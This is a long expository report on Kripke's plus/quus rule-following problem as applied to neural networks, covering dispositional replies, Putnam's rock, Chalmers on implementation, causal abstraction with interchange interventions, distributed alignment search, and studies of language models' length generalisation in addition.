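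Jones can't answer the sceptic by saying that he learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. He has used the word "count" only a finite number of times too, so the sceptic can give it a deviant reading that changes at heaps of 57. She can do the same to any rule he cites to explain "count". Insisting that he means plus now doesn't help either, because if nothing made him mean plus yesterday, nothing does today. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", but he thought no fact about Jones would block it.

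### What Jones would have said

The obvious fact to cite is that Jones would have answered 125 if someone had asked him for 68 + 57 last week. Philosophers call this a disposition. Fragility is also a disposition, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. Kripke had three objections to citing Jones's disposition.

Jones's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished hearing them, so he isn't disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and then every answer Jones would give fits both functions.

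Dispositions also include errors. Smith regularly forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function, for which 28 is the right answer, and she can't make a mistake as long as she is consistent.

Finally, meaning concerns what someone should say, which can differ from what he is disposed to say. If Jones means plus, 125 is the correct answer even on a day when he is tired and says 115.

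Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by arguing that a glass's disposition to break covers infinitely many cases. The glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before anyone got it there. In the same way, Jones would give the sum of two enormous numbers if his existing dispositions could operate on them. Paul Boghossian replied that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be the same kind of glass, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean he is disposed to beat Carlsen now.

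Jared Warren's version (2020) concentrates on errors. Jones means addition if he is stably disposed to give the sum when he is clearheaded and nothing is interfering with him, so that the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero as he does more sums. This accounts for mistakes caused by drink or exhaustion. The Stanford entry objects that Jones could fit this whole description while meaning quus and making a mistake every time he gave a sum. To exclude that case, Warren would have to define normal conditions as ones in which Jones means addition, which is what Warren set out to explain. The objection is fair but odd, because a Jones who means quus, always gives the sum and never corrects himself is hard to tell from a Jones who means plus.

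### Kripke on machines

It may seem easier to settle which function a machine computes than which function Jones means, because we can inspect the machine's workings. Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to the book and then in a 1984 lecture, where he spoke for himself and not for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes the lecture, then still unpublished, from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the states of a program that the brain runs. Functionalists therefore have to say what makes a physical object run one program rather than another.

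Part of Kripke's argument was that real machines are finite. A machine with limited storage cannot multiply numbers of every length, but it can add them. If the digits arrive in pairs, starting from the right, the machine has to remember only whether to carry a 1, however long the numbers are. To multiply, it would have to remember more and more as the numbers got longer. So a finite device can embody a procedure for adding numbers of any length, which weakens the finitude objection for addition, Kripke's famous example. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, similarly argues that a finite human mind doesn't need to contain infinitely many answers if it can carry on a process for as long as necessary.

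But machines also malfunction from time to time, and eventually they stop working. Burgess invents a function called "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some limit N and 0 for anything larger. N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, and no machine will ever produce an output that shows whether it was multiplying or nultiplying. The natural response is to ask what the machine would do if it never broke down.

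Kripke answers that malfunctioning is not a physical property, which Burgess considers the most important point in the lecture. We can use physics to describe a gear slipping, but not to establish that the gear should have stayed where it was. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program that we take it to be running, and the same event may be a fault in a multiplier and the normal operation of a nultiplier. We usually pick the program by asking what the designers intended, which we couldn't do if the machine had fallen from the sky.

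Philosophers disagree about how serious Kripke's argument is. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual definition of physical computation can meet Kripke's objections without assuming what it sets out to explain. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, extends the argument to all physical computers and thinks that, unless someone answers it, we may never know what a computer is. He distinguishes weak scepticism about a claim, which leaves open some source of evidence for it, from strong scepticism, which leaves none, and argues that Kripke's argument goes beyond the weak kind. This distinction is close to the one between underdetermination and indeterminacy.

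### What the weights settle

A network's weights are a complete recipe for turning input numbers into an output. Here is a small hand-built network that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99:

h₁ = max(0, 100x₁ + x₂ − 6856)

h₂ = max(0, 100x₁ + x₂ − 6857)

h₃ = max(0, 100x₁ + x₂ − 6858)

b = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

y = x₁ + x₂ − 120b

For almost every pair, b is 0 and the output is the sum. But on (68, 57), 100x₁ + x₂ is 6857, so h₁ is 1, the other two are 0, and b is 1. The output is 125 − 120, which is 5. Someone who had tried all 9,999 other pairs would have had no reason to expect this, but could have worked it out from the weights without running the network. A sceptic who relies only on past outputs therefore fails here, because the weights fix the output for every numerical input.

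The equations fix the function if the arithmetic is exact, but real chips round. In one common 16-bit format, the only whole numbers available near 7,000 are multiples of 4, so 6856, 6857 and 6858 are all stored as 6856. The three internal values are then always equal, b is always 0, and the network outputs 125. The same equations can therefore have an exception on one chip and none on another. Rounding can also add an exception, even to a network that consists only of y = x₁ + x₂. In the usual 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. On a chip that uses this format, the network computes something more like quus than addition. This is Kripke's gap between program and machine, but researchers can easily deal with it here by saying whether they mean the equations or the chip.

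To say that a language model adds, someone also has to specify which numbers its tokens (fragments of text such as words and numerals) stand for, and how to read an answer off the probabilities it gives for the next token. Suppose a model always completes "68 + 57 =" and similar prompts with the usual numeral for the sum. On the ordinary reading, it adds. But if each numeral n stands for 2ⁿ, then "68 + 57 = 125" means that 2⁶⁸ × 2⁵⁷ = 2¹²⁵, and the model multiplies. Both readings fit everything the model could ever write. This problem is related to Quine's proxy functions and has much the same answer. The claim that the model adds the numbers its numerals name in ordinary decimal notation is definite, even though the notation comes from us and not from the weights.

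Some numbers are too long to feed into a model. GPT-2, an early language model, learned a separate code for each of 1,024 positions in a text, and its weights contain no code for position 1,025. Other models calculate the code for a position from a formula, so their equations yield an output for a text of any length, even one too long for any computer to store. Boghossian's objection has less force against these models than against Jones, because a longer text requires more memory but no change to the weights. The output for a longer text might not be the correct sum, however. For GPT-2, "it computes addition" can only mean that it adds numbers up to a certain length. Accepting this limit seems a small concession, since a researcher who establishes that a model adds any two 300-digit numbers has still learned a great deal.

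### A fault or a different function

The weights of the network that outputs 5 for 68 + 57 determine that output, but not whether it is a mistake. The network could be an adder with a fault, or it could be correctly computing a function that has an exception for those inputs.

Geiger and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a network nearly matches the algorithm that compares pairs of shapes and faces but treats one pair of different items as if they were the same. By their own definition, the network strictly implements an algorithm with this exception written into it, because that algorithm fits exactly, though it seems natural to call the odd answer a misrepresentation. The simpler algorithm may still explain more. It may lead to better predictions, and if a larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm describes what the network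 is moving towards. They add that if we never preferred a less accurate description, it is hard to see how an internal state could misrepresent anything.

In the small adder, the two descriptions compare like this:

| Test | "Addition with a fault" | "Addition, except that 68 + 57 gives 5" | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 pairs from 0 to 99 | Matches 9,999 | Matches all | – |
| 67 + 157, outside the intended range | 224 | 224 | 104 |
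| 68 + 57, with b set to 0 by hand | 125 if the fault lies in b | No prediction | 125 |

The second row shows that an exact fit can mislead. The description with the exception fits all 10,000 pairs, but it is not the function that the equations define. That function subtracts 120 whenever 100x₁ + x₂ equals 6857, which happens for 69 pairs of whole numbers, including 67 and 157. In the third row, an intervention separates the network into a part that adds any two numbers and a part that interferes, which is a good reason to describe the network as an adder with something attached.

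David Lewis's reply to Kripke fits this case well. Lewis defended the naive thought that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different, and that nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to switch. He wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction." Boghossian objects that no clear notion of naturalness covers mathematical functions as well as physical properties, and Burgess can answer the idea only with an incredulous stare. In a network, however, we can look for the switch, and the five equations contain one while y = x₁ + x₂ does not. This gives Lewis's "something different" a plain meaning that it lacks for Jones, whose brain nobody can read this way.

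None of this makes 5 an error. If the engineer who wrote the equations mistyped something, the network has a fault. But she may have put in the exception deliberately, to recognise stolen copies, much as mapmakers have added streets that don't exist. In that case 5 is correct, and a copy on a 16-bit chip that outputs 125 is wrong. The weights are identical in both cases, so Kripke was right that they don't determine by themselves whether 5 is an error. No engineer chose the weights of a trained network, and philosophers disagree about whether its training can supply the standard that her intention supplied here.

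### Kripke's challenge as a test

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, October 2026) turns the argument into an evaluation of language models. It treats a model's training examples as its finite history of use and tests whether the model applies the same rule correctly to larger inputs.

In one set of experiments, they trained models on 50,000 additions of numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

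| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added number codes | 20 digits | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
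| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

The column markers show the model which digits line up but not how to carry. They helped more than anything else with the longest numbers, but accuracy still fell by more than half. Barman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read digits from the activations of Llama-3.2-1B. After plain training, it could recover the last digit of each input most of the time, but the last digit of the sum in only 12.7 per cent of cases, when guessing would give 10 per cent. Extra training with number codes raised this to 84.8 per cent, yet the model still failed on longer numbers. The researchers note that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to add.

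In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the models had failed only because they lacked the rule. They wrote out a column-by-column procedure in the prompt and asked for every step, with 100 problems at each length. Qwen3-32B gave the correct sum for 90 per cent of five-digit problems and 39 per cent of 35-digit problems. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero over the same range. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 for the result digit at every step and reached a final state that would give 100,000, but then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

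Their example from language is universal quantification, the logic of "all" and "every". The task was to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. The rule was to start with "true", read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. Stating this rule in the prompt helped Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with short and medium sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The researchers then trained small models from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested them on up to 100. Training these models to write out each update of the verdict let them handle longer sequences, but their accuracy still eventually collapsed.

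For a wider comparison, they tested ten models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion weights, on 214 pairs of school word problems. The two problems in each pair had the same structure, and the model had to write a formula for the first and apply it to the second. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas. It solved 181 of the 191 corresponding second problems when the quantities were ordinary, and 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

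Barman and colleagues also answer several objections to using Kripke's argument in this way. One is that training gives a model dispositions that cover new cases. They reply that the sceptic will ask why new cases should follow the pattern of the old ones. A second is that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computation. They reply that this shows that someone could program the rule into a transformer, not that it will learn the rule. A third comes from the theory of learning in the limit: a learner who assumes that a universal claim is true until a counterexample turns up will change its mind at most once. They reply that this result depends on the assumption that the words keep their meaning as the examples pile up, which the sceptic questions.

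The experiments are useful evidence about how these models generalise, but they are less closely connected to Kripke's argument than the paper suggests. The paper says that performance will collapse on longer inputs "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Kripke's argument doesn't predict this, because his sceptic chooses a quus that agrees with every answer anyone will ever give. Even a model that added flawlessly to a million digits wouldn't persuade her. Whether a model computes addition at 16 digits is a question of underdetermination, which more evidence can resolve, and here a test showed that the model fails at that length. The results also tell us little about the strongest systems of late 2026, since the models are fairly small and the researchers switched off Qwen's "thinking" mode. The paper's better point is that a correct answer doesn't reveal whether the model applied the rule,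 and the 24 sums out of 90 illustrate this well.

### Primitive meaning and shared practice

Because the dispositional answer fails, some philosophers, known as non-reductionists, stop looking for a deeper one. They hold that Jones means plus, that this is a fact in its own right, and that nobody can explain it without appealing to meaning. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves the supposed state completely mysterious. Colin McGinn replied that Kripke had never defended his assumption that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind. McDowell and Barry Stroud argue that no answer could satisfy the sceptic because she wrongly assumes that whatever Jones has in mind still needs interpreting.

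For people, this may be the best reply. Jones is more certain that he means plus than he could be of any theory about what meaning consists in. Crispin Wright holds that a speaker's best judgement about what she means helps determine what she means. But the five equations make no judgements, and we can explain everything they do without supposing that they are in a primitive state of meaning addition. A non-reductionist would need some independent reason to attribute such a state to a network, and we can't get one from reading its weights.

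Kripke's own solution concedes that no fact about Jones alone makes him mean addition. We say that he means addition when his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes look like slips, and the answer 5 does not look like a slip. On this account, an answer is wrong because other people can correct it. Attributing meaning in this way is useful because, when we ask a grocer for five apples, we need him to count as we do.

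The usual objection is that a community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what makes its practice adding rather than quadding. Boghossian also argues that if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is no fact about whether anyone complies with the community's rule for saying "Jones means addition". These are serious problems for a theory of what meaning is, but they matter less to someone who takes for granted that people can add and wants to know whether a network has made a mistake.

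*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It argues that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues observe that people in a continuing practice hold a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which records past judgements about a fixed set of cases. They add that the practice determines which answer is correct but does not explain what ability produces it.

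Networks in everyday use are less isolated than that, because people complain about wrong answers and developers change the weights. By Kripke's standard, the network that answers 5 is a faulty adder in an accounts office where the staff report the error, but it works correctly for an engineer who uses the 5 to catch thieves. Buechner asks, but does not answer, which user gets to stipulate the function a computer computes and what that user would need to know. These questions seldom cause trouble with adding machines, because nearly everyone who uses one wants the sum.

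## The view that causal structure settles which algorithm a network runs

On the causal view, which algorithm a network runs depends on how its parts affect one another, and researchers can discover this by changing the parts. For example, the users of an adding machine may get to decide which answers count as mistakes, but whether the machine carries the 1 depends on its mechanism, which anyone can check by opening the case. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a careful version of the view. The view grew partly out of replies to an argument that a rock runs every program.

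### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. A blinking light is a simple example, with two states, on and off, that each lead to the other.

Suppose we watch a rock for five minutes. Putnam held that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. So the rock's condition is different in each minute, and we can call the five conditions s₁ to s₅. If we define "on" as being in s₁, s₃ or s₅, and "off" as being in s₂ or s₄, the rock switches between on and off every minute. With other definitions, it goes through the sequence of a traffic light.

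| Minute | Rock | As a blinker | As a traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | on | green |
| 12:01 | s₂ | off | amber |
| 12:02 | s₃ | on | red |
| 12:03 | s₄ | off | green |
| 12:04 | s₅ | on | amber |

Putnam's construction works for any automaton and any length of time, because we first write down the sequence of states the automaton goes through and then define each state as whatever physical states the rock is in at the corresponding times. If having a mind only required running the right program, the rock would have a mind. Putnam took this to refute functionalism.

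Putnam had a second version of his argument for systems that, unlike a rock, take inputs and give outputs. He argued that such a system runs *every* automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. This is the version that threatens interpretability. If it is correct, a network that adds does so by every method at once, so once we know that it adds, there is nothing further to discover about how.

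### Separate parts and counterfactual inputs

The best-known reply is Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). He grants that the rock never repeats a state, but objects that the table records a single run, whereas a rule like "on leads to off" has to hold however the system comes to be on. If a cloud had passed at 12:01, the rock might have ended up in a condition that isn't in the table. An automaton may also have states that a particular run never visits. For example, a real traffic light might have a rule for what happens after a power cut, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

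Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the object contains a clock, which goes through its states reliably regardless of outside conditions, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings can stand for the states that the run never visited. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no inputs. He concludes that such automata have too little structure to be interesting, since each can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

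Inputs make the sequence of states branch, which rules out the rock with a clock because it does the same thing whatever the input. But the construction can be repaired by adding a memory that enters a different state for each possible sequence of inputs, and defining the automaton's states in terms of the memory's. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs 0. With a dial and this kind of memory, it also counts as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. So the right behaviour under counterfactual inputs is necessary for running a particular program, but it isn't enough.

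Chalmers proposes describing a computation as a list of components, each with its own value and its own rule for changing, and he requires a separate region of the physical system for each component. The rules must hold for every combination of values, including those that take one component's value from one run and another's from a different run. These requirements finally block the memory trick, because if each component keeps its own record of the inputs, a mixture of records from different runs usually leads to the wrong next state.

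Chalmers admits that the false definitions can still work in principle if every component records the full contents of all the others. But a system with three components then triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. He would like to exclude this system too, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each rule, but leaves the details open. For any object that could exist, he calls the relation between program and system "perfectly objective". A system can still run several programs at once, and our purposes may affect which of them we mention, but they don't affect whether it runs a given program.

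In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper about consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) make a similar distinction. Engineers decide which voltages in a transistor count as high and that a high voltage means "1", but the same voltage would still open the next gate if they called it "0". Ma and Kanai say that a value inside a neural network likewise has the same effect on later values even if observers disagree about what it means.

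### When an algorithm fits a network

Chalmers's test, which mixes components from different runs, was mostly a thought experiment in 1996. Researchers now carry it out on networks, using definitions precise enough for a machine to check.

They begin by writing the algorithm as a causal model. This is a list of variables with the values each can take, plus a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. In symbols, M = (V, F), where V is the set of variables and F the set of rules. The circuit that compares two pairs, which stood for shapes and faces or for coin tosses in the earlier example, is a causal model with four inputs:

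b₁ = 1 if a₁ = a₂, and 0 otherwise

b₂ = 1 if a₃ = a₄, and 0 otherwise

c = 1 if b₁ = b₂, and 0 otherwise

A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and arithmetic as its rules. Whether the network runs the algorithm is therefore a question about two causal models, the low-level network (L) and the high-level algorithm (H).

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a source input s and record the value of some part Z. We then run it on a base input b, but replace Z's value with the recorded one and recompute everything downstream. We write the result as L(b; Z ← Z(s)). Many interpretability papers call this activation patching. We can do the same to the algorithm, for example by setting its variable b₁ to the value it has on the source input.

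To match the two, we sort the network's variables into groups that don't overlap, with one group for each variable of the algorithm and one for variables to ignore. For each group, we also need a map from the group's values to the values of its counterpart. H is a constructive causal abstraction of L if two routes always lead to the same place. On one route we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the other we translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it:

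τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on whole groups in the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, Run gives the values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every i that has a counterpart. Feeding in an input counts as an intervention, so an algorithm that gets even one ordinary output wrong is not an abstraction of the network.

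Trained networks seldom meet this standard exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With n inputs, and X as the variable matched to Z:

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ [τ(L(b; Z ← Z(s))) = H(τ(b); X ← X(τ(s)))]

The sum runs over every pair of base and source inputs, and the square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If the base and source were always the same input, IIA would be ordinary accuracy.

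### The network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a network that compares two pairs of numbers. Its first layer contains two copies of the mismatch detectors from the small network near the start of this report:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The second layer compares the size of the two mismatches and passes on each one:

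k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = h₁ + h₂

k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output combines them:

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "yes, the two pairs have the same relation", and anything above 0 means "no". The minus signs before 0.99 are needed because with plus signs, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly output "no". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula for the larger network behind this one, with the minus signs.

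| Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | y | Network | Algorithm: b₁, b₂, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1, 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |

So the network gives the right answers, but the table alone doesn't show that it uses b₁ and b₂ to get them. To test that, we match b₁ to the group {h₁, h₂} and b₂ to {h₃, h₄}, and ignore the second layer. A group translates as 1 if its two values are equal and as 0 if they differ.

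With the third row as the base and the fourth as the source, h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0 in the base run, and h₃ and h₄ are both 0. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with the source's values, 0 and 0, while leaving h₃ and h₄ unchanged makes everything in the second layer 0, so y is 0 and the network outputs yes. The algorithm also gives yes, because b₁ takes the source's value of 1, which matches the base's value of 1 that b₂ keeps. Neither input produces a yes by itself. The new output comes from combining "the first pair matches" in one run with "the second pair matches" in the other, which is strong evidence that the network represents the two facts separately.

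If each of the four input values is 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs and 256 pairs of base and source. The prediction for b₁ is correct for all of them, so the IIA is 100 per cent. Suppose we match b₁ to h₁ alone instead. On the base (0, 1, 1, 1), h₁ is already 0, so copying a 0 from a source whose first pair matches changes nothing. The network still outputs no, but the algorithm predicts yes. This match is right for 176 of the 256 pairs, or 69 per cent, which is only about 19 points above the score for a part that had no effect.

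The definition covers only internal values that some input produces. If we set h₁ and h₂ to 1 by hand, the map translates them as a match because they are equal, but the network behaves as if the pair differed. No input makes both of them 1, so this doesn't count against the algorithm. The algorithm therefore describes the network in its normal range of operation, but may be wrong about what happens when someone forces it outside that range.

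### Rotating the activations

The groups were easy to find because somebody built the network with them in mind. Training has no reason to be so tidy, and it often spreads one piece of information over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1:

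h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1). The simplest algorithm for this task keeps a copy of each input and checks whether both are 1. If we match its first copy to h₁ and run an interchange intervention with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm outputs yes, because its first copy changes to 1 and its second is already 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs no, and the match fails.

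But the two activations are just the inputs turned through 20 degrees, so turning them back recovers the inputs:

r₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

r₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

The equalities are exact before rounding. If we swap r₁ instead of h₁ and then turn the result forward again, h₁ and h₂ become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs yes. The algorithm fits after all, but its variables are directions in activation space, and neither corresponds to a single neuron.

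Nobody could find the right rotation by eye in a layer of hundreds of neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. Researchers first write down an algorithm and decide which layer to examine and how many rotated coordinates to give each variable. They then carry out a large number of interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates, compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjust the rotation a little to reduce the disagreement. The network's own weights don't change. If R is the rotation and h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and source, the network continues from

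R⁻¹(the untouched coordinates of R(h(b)) + the chosen coordinates of R(h(s)))

The rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that recodes the activations before researchers match them to the algorithm's variables. Coordinates that match no variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these coordinates as holding activity irrelevant to the behaviour under study.

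Choosing the number of coordinates by trial and error is slow in a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that choice part of the learning too, and applied the method to the language model Alpaca.

Rotation relaxes one of Chalmers's conditions, that each component occupy its own physical region, because it lets several variables share the same neurons. Chalmers thought the condition might be too strict, since a computer can move data around in memory, but he warned that the extra structure would be lost if arbitrary mappings of the whole system could define the components. A rotation is far from arbitrary, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that completely unrestricted alignment maps bring Putnam's problem back.

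### The result on hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a three-layer network that was trained rather than built by hand. The task was the same comparison of two pairs, which psychologists call hierarchical equality and have used to study relational reasoning in children and animals. Each object was a random list of numbers. The researchers trained the network until it made no errors, even on new objects. They then froze it and tested three algorithms against it, all of which solve the task. The scores below are the best IIA for the first layer. Guessing would give about 0.50.

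| Algorithm's intermediate variables | After a learned rotation | Best group of neurons in a search | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| What the first object is | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network doesn't appear to run the algorithm in the top row when examined neuron by neuron, but the algorithm fits perfectly after a rotation. The search over neurons tried only neighbouring ones and missed the grouping that scored 0.73, but no grouping came close to 1.00. In the later layers, even the rotated scores for the top row fell to 0.67 and then 0.53, as one would expect if the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

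The bottom row is as important as the top one. Its algorithm, which remembers the first object and does all the comparing at the end, would give the same answers but fails the test. The researchers also checked whether the coordinates that carried "the first pair matches" merely stored the objects, and this check scored only 0.51. The middle row's algorithm passes, but it is compatible with the top row's because it describes the same process and leaves out the second pair. It is harder to tell whether *incompatible* algorithms can pass. Researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it, a strategy Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where", so a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't show that no other would get one.

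A powerful search might also find structure that training never put there. To check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which could only guess at the task. The search achieved nothing in small networks, but scores rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The researchers take this as reassurance that the method can't create behaviour from nothing. That seems fair for networks as small as the trained ones, but the higher scores are a reason for caution with very large ones.

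A second experiment shows why it was necessary to look inside the coordinates as well. It used a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a car. The hypothesis was that BERT stores whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"), and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the direction of the implication. After rotation, this algorithm also had an IIA of 1.00. But the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between the two words split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of up to 0.98. So BERT had apparently stored the two words there without yet working out the relation. A perfect IIA is good evidence that a part of the network carries enough information to play a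 variable's role, but that information may be less processed than the variable's name suggests.

### An objective fact, given the inputs and outputs

If the view is right, Quine's argument doesn't extend to algorithms. Two researchers who disagree about whether the first layer compares the objects or remembers one of them can settle the question by running the interventions and comparing the scores, 1.00 and 0.52. They don't need a translation manual, because the claim is about which changes inside the network produce which changes in its output, and renaming the variables wouldn't change either score.

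A network's weights, unlike Jones's past answers, distinguish adding from adding with a hidden exception, and the view relies on this difference against Kripke. But a claim about which algorithm a network runs must still state the range of inputs it covers. The hand-built network runs the comparison algorithm on 0s and 1s, but on (1000, 0, 1, 0) its output is 8.01, so it answers no although both pairs differ. Its approximation fails whenever one mismatch is more than 199 times as large as the other.

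Geiger, Harding and Icard propose a condition they call "No Computation without Abstraction", under which a system runs an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system, possibly after recoding. They present this as a minimum and think a useful explanation usually requires more.

The view also assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. τ has to translate the network's inputs and outputs as well as its internal values, and no experiment on the network supplies that part of the translation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues say that it follows from how people use and train the network. In the hand-built example, we read an output of 0 as "yes". If we read it as "no" instead, the weights and the effect of every intervention on them stay the same, but the network now computes the opposite function and correctly reports whether exactly one of the two pairs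 matches.

Once the inputs and outputs have meanings, the causal role of an internal value can largely determine what it represents, as with the gate that compared two faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this suggestion from functionalist philosophers, and set aside the "thorny and important questions" of how the inputs and outputs get their meanings. These questions are easy for a calculator, because we print the digits on the keys. They are harder for the word "deception" in a language model's prompt, because the model's internal causal structure can show how the word affects later activations but not why it means deception.

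## How many algorithms pass the same causal tests

More than one algorithm may score 100 per cent on interchange interventions for the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with only a few neurons per layer to compute logic gates, then counted how many explanations met the field's criteria.

### Counting every explanation

Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

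The circuit-first search, called "where-then-what", first finds the parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, then looks for ways to read each of these circuits as logic. A reading sorts every neuron's activations into 0s and 1s and specifies which logic gate the neuron computes from the neurons before it. In the XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with about 536 valid readings each on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations of how the network tells whether two bits differ.

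The algorithm-first search applies the "what-then-where" strategy of distributed alignment search to groups of neurons. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR and counted only minimal mappings, which contain no unnecessary neurons. They still found 159 mappings with perfect scores.

As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had just one circuit explanation. Training a network on up to four tasks together reduced the number of explanations, presumably because a neuron that serves several tasks can play fewer different roles in each. The problem also extends beyond logic gates, since a network trained to recognise digits contained 3,209 circuits.

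By these criteria, the thousands of explanations are clearly non-identifiable. Whether they are also indeterminate depends on what they disagree about.

### Two formulas in one network

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both, which we can call the "either but not both" formula:

p = x₁ or x₂

q = x₁ and x₂

output = p and not q

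Another is to look for each input occurring without the other, which we can call the "one without the other" formula:

r = x₁ and not x₂

s = x₂ and not x₁

output = r or s

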